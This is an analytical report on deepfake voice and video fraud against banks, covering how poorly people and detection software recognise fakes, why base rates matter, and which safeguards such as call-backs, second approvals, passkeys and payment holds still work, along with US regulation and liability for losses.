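Warning people about deepfakes does not always help, because they still need to be able to notice flaws in the fake. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023), 32.9% of people who watched a high-quality deepfake without a warning noticed something odd, compared with 34.1% of those who saw only genuine videos. When the researchers warned people that at least one of five videos was fake, 21.6% selected only the fake. Picking one video at random would succeed 20% of the time.

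Distraction may matter less than the lack of a warning. Gohsen and colleagues gave 30 people a light memory task while they judged newsreaders' voices, and the task didn't generally make their judgements less accurate. Showing them related news footage at the same time improved their accuracy. But a light memory task doesn't recreate the pressure of a call from an impatient executive.

### Employees' confidence in themselves

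If Tandem had asked employees to rate themselves, the answers would probably have been no better as a measure of ability. In the experiment by Bhatti and colleagues, 73% of participants took one AI voice in a calm banking scam for a human, and the most common confidence rating for that clip was "very confident". In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 22 of 24 participants knew the term "deepfake" and most were confident that they could detect one. They judged fakes of familiar people correctly only 23% of the time. (The fakes of familiar people may simply have been better, since there is more footage of celebrities to train on.)

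Technical knowledge helps only slightly. Müller and Choong found that players who gave themselves the top rating for IT skill scored about four points higher than the rest, and scores did not differ between the other four levels.

A manager's confidence in employees is even less direct evidence of their ability than the employees' own confidence. Managers rarely find out how many fakes their employees missed, so they have little to base an estimate on unless they run tests. None of the experiments had managers predict how well their staff would do.

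### Why rarity matters

Experiments usually include as many fakes as genuine clips, but almost all of a bank's calls are genuine. If a bank received 2,000 calls, 2 of them fake, and its staff caught 70% of fakes but also suspected 20% of genuine callers, they would suspect about 400 genuine callers and at most 2 fake ones. These invented rates are slightly better than those in most of the experiments above.

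| | Staff suspect the call | Staff trust the call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake calls | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Genuine calls | 399.6 | 1,598.4 | 1,998 |

On average, the staff would suspect about 400 genuine callers to catch 1.4 fakes. The chance that a suspicion is right follows from Bayes' theorem, where *h* is the hit rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the share of calls that are fake:

$$\frac{hb}{hb+f(1-b)}=\frac{0.7\times 0.001}{0.7\times 0.001+0.2\times 0.999}\approx 0.35\%$$

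If the same employees took a laboratory test with equal numbers of real and fake calls, 78% of their suspicions would be right. Outside the laboratory, overall accuracy is even less useful. The staff are right about 80% of the calls, while a colleague who never suspected anybody would be right about 99.9% of them but miss both fakes.

After a few dozen awkward conversations with real customers, most employees would stop suspecting one caller in five. They would then raise fewer false alarms but also catch fewer deepfakes. The Czech players, who suspected almost nothing, are probably a better guide to how employees behave on an ordinary working day.

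A larger share of staff's suspicions would be right if they worried only about calls that could do damage, even if they were no better at hearing fakes. Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 callers ask for a payment or a password reset, and that both fakes are among them. With the same rates, staff would suspect 3.6 genuine callers and 1.4 fake ones, so 28% of their suspicions would be right.

### Whether training helps

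Training can improve detection in experiments, but the gains tend to be modest. In the meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, average accuracy was 65.1% in experiments that tried to improve detection. Some of these gave people help from AI or exaggerated the flaws in fake videos, neither of which is training in the usual sense. In a newer meta-analysis, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (2026), Stockner, Convertino and colleagues found 62.2% accuracy for similar attempts with faces and urged caution about the practical relevance of such figures.

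Practice with immediate feedback seems to help a little. Players in Müller and Choong's game were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds, compared with 71% for those who had played more than 15 rounds. Improvement stopped after about 20 rounds. Some of the improvement may not be due to learning, because the people who kept playing may have been better from the start.

*Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a literature review by Somoray, Miller and Holmes, describes the results of interventions to improve detection as mixed. In 2023, Mai and colleagues played people examples of fake voices before testing them, which improved detection by less than 4%, according to the magazine Nautilus. Malinka and colleagues cite one training programme that raised detection by 33% and a study in which teaching people visual cues made no significant difference.

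Recognising more deepfakes is of little use if employees' false alarms about genuine recordings rise as much. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* describes three experiments in which people watched a fake video of someone appearing to admit guilt. A general warning that deepfakes exist did not make viewers more likely to think that this video was fake, but it did make them less likely to think the person guilty. The warning seems to have made them more distrustful without helping them recognise the fake, and an awareness course could easily have the same effect.

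The best evidence on large-scale workplace training comes from email. In a randomised experiment described in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees at a large US healthcare organisation. They concluded that annual security courses and training embedded in the phishing exercises both offer limited value. Witts, in *Phishing Training Falls Short*, puts the reduction in phishing rates at 1.7%.

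Interactive training did better than static pages, according to the University of Chicago's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Common Types of Cybersecurity Training*. Employees who completed interactive sessions were less likely to fall for later simulations. But people who finish a training session may be more careful to begin with, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

The 1.7% figure can't be applied directly to phone calls. An employee can inspect an email's address and links at length, whereas a caller expects an immediate answer and can talk the employee out of any doubts. Email training can also teach fairly stable facts, such as how to read a web address, while the flaws in cloned voices change with each new generation of software. Teaching staff to recognise cloned voices will therefore probably work no better than teaching them to recognise phishing emails.

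The setting does carry over. Ho and colleagues tested busy people at work on rare events they weren't expecting, and the effect was small. A course that raises scores by five or ten points in a quiet room could easily help much less at a branch a few months later. This is awkward for Tandem, which sells such training.

### The cues in Tandem's slides

Weathers and Richardson teach three lists of cues in their slides, and the words in each list start with the same letter. The visual cues are blurry, blinking, blocking, bumpy and balanced. The audio cues are sync, stop, sound, static and strange. The behavioural cues are urgent, unusual, unfamiliar and underhanded.

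A good cue appears often in fakes and rarely in genuine calls, and attackers can't easily remove it. Most of the audio cues do poorly on this test. "Static" presumably refers to background noise, which is also common in real phone calls. Listeners in the study by Barrington and colleagues often mentioned background noise as a clue, but the researchers found that it had no significant effect on performance and advise people to ignore it.

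"Stop" presumably refers to odd pauses. Bhatti and colleagues found that people took pauses, stutters and filler words such as "um" as signs of a human speaker, so the researchers' AI voices, which had "ums" and pauses written into their scripts, often passed as human. Participants disagreed about sudden changes of pace, which some heard as a human mistake and others as a software glitch. Barrington and colleagues found that their best listeners mentioned accent and speech pace more often than the worst did, which suggests, but does not prove, that some audio cues still work.

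A blurred face or a strange edge may still expose a crude fake and is a good reason to be suspicious, but a video without such flaws is not necessarily genuine. The LTX videos in *DF26* looked as real to people as genuine ones, although some detection software found traces of fakery in them. An employee who has learned to look for blinking and blur might trust a good fake more because it passes those checks.

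The behavioural cues don't depend on the quality of the fake, because an attacker who wants money by noon has to ask for it however good the cloned voice is. These cues would also apply to the hedge fund callers, who probably used their own voices. They can raise false alarms, because genuine customers and executives often make urgent and unusual requests, and none of the experiments here measured how many real frauds the four words would catch. Still, the rarity example shows why focusing on the request should produce fewer false alarms than focusing on the voice.

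In their slides, Weathers and Richardson tell employees to ask "What risk does this create?" instead of "Is this a deepfake?", and Tandem's report recommends focusing on context rather than just content. This is better advice than the two lists of visual and audio cues earlier in the slides.

### Whether low confidence is a failing

Tandem presents its respondents' lack of confidence as a gap that institutions should close with exercises, repetition and a better security culture. There is a reasonable case for this. Tandem asked about "AI-driven threats", which is broader than recognising a voice, and employees can learn to report a strange request even if they can't say what is wrong with it. A manager who has never tested the staff doesn't know how they would respond, and has good reason to find out. Low confidence may also reflect neglect at some institutions, where a payments team, for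 example, has never heard of voice cloning.

Low confidence is about right, though, as an estimate of whether employees can recognise a deepfake. In the experiments above, people who expected fakes and listened closely still missed between three and seven in ten of them, and they suspected a quarter to more than a third of what was genuine. People who don't expect fakes may notice almost none. The evidence does not support high confidence, and "moderate" confidence fits the better laboratory results but is too generous for an ordinary phone call.

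The experiments didn't test bank employees on real calls, and staff who handle payments every day may be more alert than volunteers. But they would have to be far better at spotting fakes than the people in these studies to justify the 8%. More training might raise that percentage without making it any more accurate, which would leave the institution worse off. A bank would be making a more serious mistake if its managers doubted that staff could recognise a cloned voice but still let one employee send money based on a phone call.

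## Which safeguards work when a deepfake is not recognised

An employee who can't tell a cloned voice from a real one can still stop a fraud by refusing to act on a phone call alone. Much of the advice to institutions now builds on this. Tandem recommends that they use trusted channels, call back using contact details they already have, and make no exceptions, "even if they are an executive or an important vendor". *Social engineering with deepfakes on the rise* (Gibson, 2026) reports similar advice from Gartner, which says companies should move on from teaching employees to "spot the fake" and make verification the expected response to any consequential request, whether by email, voice, video or an AI application.

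In their April slides, Weathers and Richardson cite a February 2026 paper on the same problem by the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council (FSSCC), an industry body that works with the US government on security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partnership to Help Financial Services Firms Address Gen AI-Related Cyber Risks* describes the paper, which covers ten types of attack and the tools against each. The paper also includes a "maturity model", a set of steps for institutions at different levels of sophistication, because small ones often lack the money and expertise to do everything. Biometric Update's *Better Identity Coalition partners on gen-AI fraud threat mitigation guidance* quotes the paper's warning that there is "no single solution".

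### Call-back verification

In call-back verification, the employee ends the call and contacts the supposed caller on a number or channel already on record. Even a perfect voice clone doesn't defeat this check, because the attacker doesn't control the real person's phone. If the rule applies to every request of a certain type, the employee doesn't have to suspect a fake for the check to work.

A callback check fails if the employee uses a number that the attacker supplied, for example in an email signature. Something similar may have happened at Arup, where the employee reportedly accepted confirmation in the fraudsters' video meeting instead of dialling the chief financial officer's usual number. An attacker can also defeat the check by persuading a mobile operator to move the right number to a new SIM card, or by changing the number in the institution's records.

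Jagtiani and colleagues estimate that a call-back adds about three minutes to a suspicious payment. If a hypothetical bank made 2,000 of these calls a year and staff time cost $60 an hour, the calls would cost $6,000 a year and break even if they prevented one $240,000 loss every 40 years. This calculation excludes the cost of genuine payments missing a deadline because nobody answers the phone, which is probably larger.

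The institution also has to decide which payments need a call. One example rule from Jagtiani and colleagues requires a voice call for any payment over $500,000, but a fraudster could ask for less. They also propose a warning light in the payment system that turns yellow or red for a new payee or an unusual amount, in which case staff would have to call back before releasing the money. This rule is better because an attacker can choose the amount but usually needs the money to go to an unfamiliar account.

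### Second approvals, delays and limits

Requiring two people to approve a payment helps only if the second person checks the request independently. If an attacker's story has a 50% chance of convincing any one employee, it has a 25% chance of convincing two who judge it independently. If the second employee trusts the first, the chance is still 50%. The second approver should contact the finance chief or look for a contract rather than ask a colleague whether the request is genuine. This safeguard can be expensive for a small credit union, which may have only one person at work on a Friday afternoon who can approve a wire.

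Delaying a risky payment gives people time to check it, but the delay only prevents fraud if someone does. Jagtiani and colleagues argue that banks gain more from slowing down risky payments than from predicting fraud perfectly, and accept that large legitimate payments may take 15 to 20 minutes instead of a few. The bank can also use the time to look into the receiving account. The Dallas Fed notes that Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets banks share customer and transaction data with each other.

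As evidence that delays work, Jagtiani and colleagues cite British figures on authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money. Losses fell by 2% in 2024 and cases by 20%, after banks invested in monitoring and ways to interrupt payments. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the figures don't separate the effect of delays from that of other measures. The average loss per case must also have risen by about 22% (0.98/0.80), so the banks may mostly have stopped smaller frauds. Britain also began requiring banks to reimburse many victims in October 2024, which gave them another reason to act.

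A limit on how much one employee can send doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, but it has to apply to the day's total. Arup's employee made 15 transfers, and if there had been a limit on each transfer, the fraudsters would just have asked for more of them. Someone also has to be able to raise the limit for genuine business, and the attacker will target that person next.

All of these controls annoy people. Jagtiani and colleagues expect fraud teams to object to delays, business units to ask for exceptions, and executives to ask why the bank is questioning legitimate payments. They estimate that running AI-based fraud monitoring adds 10–15% to a fraud department's operating costs in the first six to 12 months.

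### Login and account recovery

Passkeys and physical security keys defend against a caller who wants access to an employee's account rather than a payment. Each stores a secret cryptographic key, which the device uses to sign a one-time challenge from the website. The signature works only for the real site's address, so an employee on a copy of the login page can't give the attacker anything that works on the real one.

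Most other methods lack this protection. Help Net Security's *Financial groups lay out a plan to fight AI identity attacks* (2026) describes a companion paper to the FSSCC's that warns that attackers can phish passwords, text-message codes and push approvals. ISACA's *Future-Proof Access* adds that attackers can wear people down by sending approval prompts until somebody accepts one.

Passkeys would probably have stopped the hedge fund callers, who often used a switch to passkeys as their pretext. The pretext was clever because switching to passkeys is good advice.

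Once the login is secure, an attacker's easiest way in is the recovery process for people who have lost their device. If a help desk technician will register a new passkey for anyone with a convincing story, the passkey protects very little. Gartner advises companies to protect account recovery and payment authorisation in the same way, and to watch for abuse even after a successful login or password reset.

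A technician could call the employee's number on record, ask the employee's manager to confirm, or require the employee to bring an identity card to an office. Employees who really have lost their phones will wait longer, perhaps all morning. The institution also has to buy and replace security keys, and persuade staff to use them. Jeremy Grant, who coordinates the Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, told Help Net Security that after decades of advice to choose strong passwords, some people think going without one makes them less secure.

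### Voice recognition and live checks on customers

Call centres that identify customers by voice have a more basic problem, because voice cloning imitates what they check. Wagman's *AI-enabled bank fraud is a problem right now* quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, calling it "crazy" that banks still use voice verification.

A bank could instead send a request to the customer's banking app, which the customer approves with a passkey. It could keep voice recognition as a warning system and ask more questions when the match is poor, though a good match no longer proves much. Customers without a smartphone need another route, such as a call-back or a branch visit, but attackers will claim to be one of them.

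For customers who open accounts online, many institutions use liveness checks, which test whether a live person is at the camera. In an active check, the person is told to turn their head or read out numbers, for example. In a passive check, software examines the picture without giving instructions. FinCEN lists live checks among its best practices, but warns that criminals can generate audio and video responses to the prompts.

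Criminals can also replace the camera feed, so the bank has to test whether the picture comes from a real camera as well as whether the face looks alive. A customer who reports repeated technical problems should get a stricter check, such as a branch visit. That will be unfair to some genuine customers with old phones or bad lighting, and a few will probably open their account elsewhere.

A mobile driver's licence can be verified without relying on appearance, because the issuing state signs it cryptographically. A deepfake can copy a face but not a private key, as Help Net Security explains. This safeguard can still fail if a criminal steals an unlocked phone or tricks the state into issuing a licence in somebody else's name. For now the main obstacle is that, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, such digital documents are in short supply.

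### Detection software

Institutions would need fewer of these rules if software could reliably recognise deepfakes. Vendors often advertise very high accuracy, but detectors have been much less accurate in independent tests on realistic material.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on suspected fakes and genuine media that people had flagged online in 2024, including 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item, so 50% is equivalent to guessing. Freely available detectors that had scored close to 100% on older research collections scored about half that on this material, and many were close to guessing.

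The 22 commercial models in the same study did better than the free ones but worse than human forensic analysts, who can trace a clip to its source. None of the models reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). The test was harder than everyday use in one respect, because people tend to flag material they can't judge themselves. But it also favoured commercial audio detectors, because Chandra and colleagues used some of those detectors' results to help decide which clips were fake.

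Detectors for deepfaked faces also perform poorly. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) tested detectors on more than 500,000 fake images they had made, and fewer than half of the detectors had an AUC above 60%. Basic changes such as JPEG compression could make the detectors considerably worse, and a customer's phone may compress a photo this way before sending it to the bank.

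*On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of telephone banking, provides the most useful test for a bank. A fake voice on a phone call has passed through a loudspeaker or a cable and then the phone network, all of which distort the sound. In the study, 80 people acted out genuine and fraudulent calls to bank agents, using voice software of their choice. Detectors trained only on ordinary research data did far worse on these calls than in the laboratory.

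Delgado and colleagues trained detectors on fakes sent through real phone calls. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine calls, the best all-round system caught 88% of the fakes fed directly into the phone and 76% of those played through a loudspeaker.

Those results are much better than people's. In the earlier example of 2,000 calls, this system would flag about 20 genuine callers instead of 400, and catch 1.5 to 1.8 of the 2 fakes. More than nine in ten alarms would still be false, but if the bank ran the software only on the 20 callers who asked for a payment or a password reset, it would average 0.18 false alarms. But the results come from staged calls, and real criminals can try different voice software until one gets through. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) still lists detecting cloned voices during live phone calls as an unsolved problem.

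Newer results look far better. In October 2026, the best commercial detectors scored 99.9% on a benchmark of 4,524 short English clips, half of them AI-generated, run by the company Podonos. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reports this result and was published by Neural Defend, which makes the two top-ranked models. Podonos kept the correct answers secret and scored the predictions, but Neural Defend ran its own software to produce them. Vendors also see their results before deciding whether to publish them, so the list may be missing some bad ones.

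The clips are very different from calls to a bank. The genuine half comes from three public collections of recorded speech, so a detector could do well partly by learning what those collections sound like. Podonos has made versions that imitate phone lines but has not published results for them.

Even on these clean clips, the other commercial systems' error rates varied widely. In the results that Selvarajan and colleagues reproduce, Hive missed 30.5% of the fakes, and Reality Defender flagged as fake 53.7% of the genuine speech it accepted. Pindrop, which also ran one of the September surveys, missed 3.7% of the fakes and flagged 6.2% of the genuine clips. At that rate, a bank would get 124 false alarms from 2,000 genuine calls.

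A bank should ask a vendor to trial its detection software on the bank's own phone lines. The bank also needs a rule for what employees do when the software raises no alarm. An employee who takes the lack of an alarm as proof that the caller is genuine may skip the call-back, which would leave the bank worse off than without the software.

### A Friday request for $240,000

Suppose that at 4:40 on a Friday afternoon, a payments employee at a small bank gets a call in the finance chief's voice. The caller says the bank must send $240,000 to a new supplier before the day's wire deadline or lose a contract. The caller also claims to be about to board a plane and says they won't be reachable. The voice is an excellent clone, and the employee doesn't doubt it.

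The table shows what each safeguard would do in the basic case and in two harder versions. It leaves out voice recognition and liveness checks because they protect customer accounts and would not be used here.

| Safeguard | Basic case | Attacker has changed the phone number on record | Senior person demands an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-back | Stops it, if the employee waits for an answer | Fails, because the attacker answers | Fails if the employee gives in |
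| Second approval | Stops it if the second person checks independently | Fails if both people use the same number | Stops it if the second person feels free to refuse |
| Hold on new payees until the next working day | Gives the bank until Monday to reach the finance chief | Helps if the bank also tries another contact | Fails if one person can release the payment |
| Limit of $100,000 per employee per day | Caps the loss at $100,000 that day | Same | Fails if the senior person can raise the limit at once |
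| Phishing-resistant login | No effect, since the employee is a genuine user | May have kept the attacker out of the records | No effect |
| Detection software | May flag the voice | May flag the voice on either call | Helps only if staff can't ignore the alarm |

The changed phone number is the more serious of the two complications, because the fraud can succeed even when the employee follows the call-back procedure. For example, an attacker might call the help desk on Tuesday in the finance chief's cloned voice and report a new mobile number. When the same voice requests a payment on Friday, the employee hangs up, dials the number on record, and reaches the attacker, who confirms the request. The second approver sees that the call-back was completed and approves the payment.

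The bank has to treat a change of contact details as seriously as a payment. The help desk should confirm the change through the old number or in person, and the system should send an alert to the old contact. Staff could also refuse to rely on any number that changed in the last two weeks, and use another route, such as the finance chief's assistant. Gartner's advice to compare reports of impersonation with account recoveries, new devices and payments would also help, because a new phone number on Tuesday and a new supplier on Friday are ordinary separately but worth questioning together.

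A demand for an exception to the call-back rule may come from an angry caller using a cloned voice or from a real executive who has also been deceived. The employee can't tell which, so the rule has to apply to both. If an institution exempts its executives from call-backs, anyone who can imitate an executive is exempt too.

Even when a policy says "no exceptions", it is hard for a junior employee to say that to the person who sets their pay. The finance chief could help by telling staff in advance, preferably in writing, that nobody will get into trouble for calling back to verify a request. For real emergencies, the bank can name two other people who can verify a payment through a separate channel, so that staff replace the usual check instead of skipping it. A genuine payment will still occasionally be late, and the bank should decide beforehand to accept that.

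### Rehearsing the case

A tabletop exercise on this case needs the people who would be involved in a real incident: the payments employee, a second approver, the finance chief, the help desk, and someone from compliance. A facilitator reads out the story in stages and asks what each person would do.

1. The call comes in at 4:40. The payments employee says what happens next, and shows where the call-back number is.
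2. The finance chief's phone goes to voicemail, and the caller rings again, furious about the delay. The group has to decide who can refuse, and who takes over if the approver has left for the weekend.
3. The help desk finds that it changed the finance chief's number on Tuesday. The group works out who would have noticed, and whether anyone would have told the payments team.
4. The wire went out at 5:10. Someone has to ask the receiving bank to freeze and return the money, report the crime to the FBI and preserve the evidence.

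Asking staff how they would handle a fraudulent payment request can expose weaknesses in the safeguards. The written procedure may require a call-back without specifying where to get the phone number. The only person with the receiving bank's emergency contact may be on holiday, or the finance chief may admit to having asked for a similar exception to procedure last month.

A tabletop exercise tests the plan more than the staff, because everyone taking part knows that the caller is fake. Jagtiani and colleagues suggest drills with synthetic voices and video to test whether staff follow the call-back rule, keep to their limits when a request seems to come from a senior executive, and apply extra checks to urgent payments. They also suggest that the bank fix any weakness and retest it within 30 days.

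Tandem and Jagtiani and colleagues both recommend exercises, but neither provides data on whether people respond better to a real attack afterwards. Ho and colleagues found little benefit from phishing training, but that training was mostly about judging emails, while an exercise practises a procedure. A bank could test this by making unannounced calls before and after an exercise and counting how many employees call back. It would have to repeat the calls a few months later, since almost anyone will remember the rule the following week.

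### What US authorities expect

FinCEN's 2024 alert recommends multifactor authentication, including phishing-resistant types, and live checks. No US authority discussed here tells banks to buy deepfake detectors. The alert also reminds institutions of their existing duty to report suspicious activity. That duty covers attempted crimes, so the Friday request would normally call for a suspicious activity report (SAR) even if the bank stopped the payment.

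In August 2021, the federal banking agencies issued joint guidance on logins through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council. The agencies consider a password alone inadequate for high-risk users and transactions, and expect multifactor authentication or controls of similar strength. The guidance also covers call centres and IT help desks, but it predates cheap voice cloning. Help Net Security reports that the industry wants an update so that institutions can adopt newer tools without worrying about whether they comply.

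New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises state-chartered banks and insurers among others, gave more specific advice on deepfakes in an October 2024 letter. The department advised institutions to consider authentication that deepfakes can't imitate, such as digital certificates and security keys, and to avoid authentication by text message, voice or video. The letter created no new obligations, but the department's binding cybersecurity regulation has since November 2025 required multifactor authentication for almost everyone who uses an institution's systems, with some exceptions for small firms.

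Most of the 2026 developments that these industry sources describe are proposals. The FSSCC's companion paper recommends 20 actions to policymakers, including updating federal guidance on liveness checks. The Treasury has promised guidance on how institutions can use digital identity documents when they take on customers, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. A bill in Congress, HR 7270, would fund grants to combat identity fraud. These measures could make forged customers rarer, but they wouldn't require staff to verify a finance chief's request by calling back.

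### Who bears the loss

In the Friday case the bank loses its own money, unless it recovers the wire or has insurance that covers the loss. Policies often pay much less for social engineering than for other crimes.

In the US, most business wires are governed by Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted. If the deceived employee works for a business customer, as at Arup, the business would usually bear the loss, because someone with authority ordered the payment. If nobody with authority ordered it, the bank generally has to refund the payment, unless it acted in good faith and followed a commercially reasonable security procedure agreed with the customer. A bank that relied only on a voice match might now struggle to persuade a court that its procedure was reasonable.

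The federal rules on electronic transfers (Regulation E) limit consumers' losses from payments that someone else made without their permission. They generally protect a customer if a criminal uses a cloned voice to get into the account and move money electronically, but not a grandparent who hears a cloned voice and sends the money personally. They also exclude most wires.

British banks must reimburse most customers who are tricked into sending money, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. A US bank usually covers the loss when a deepfake deceives its staff but not when one deceives a customer, so it has less financial reason than a British bank to delay a payment that the customer insists on making.
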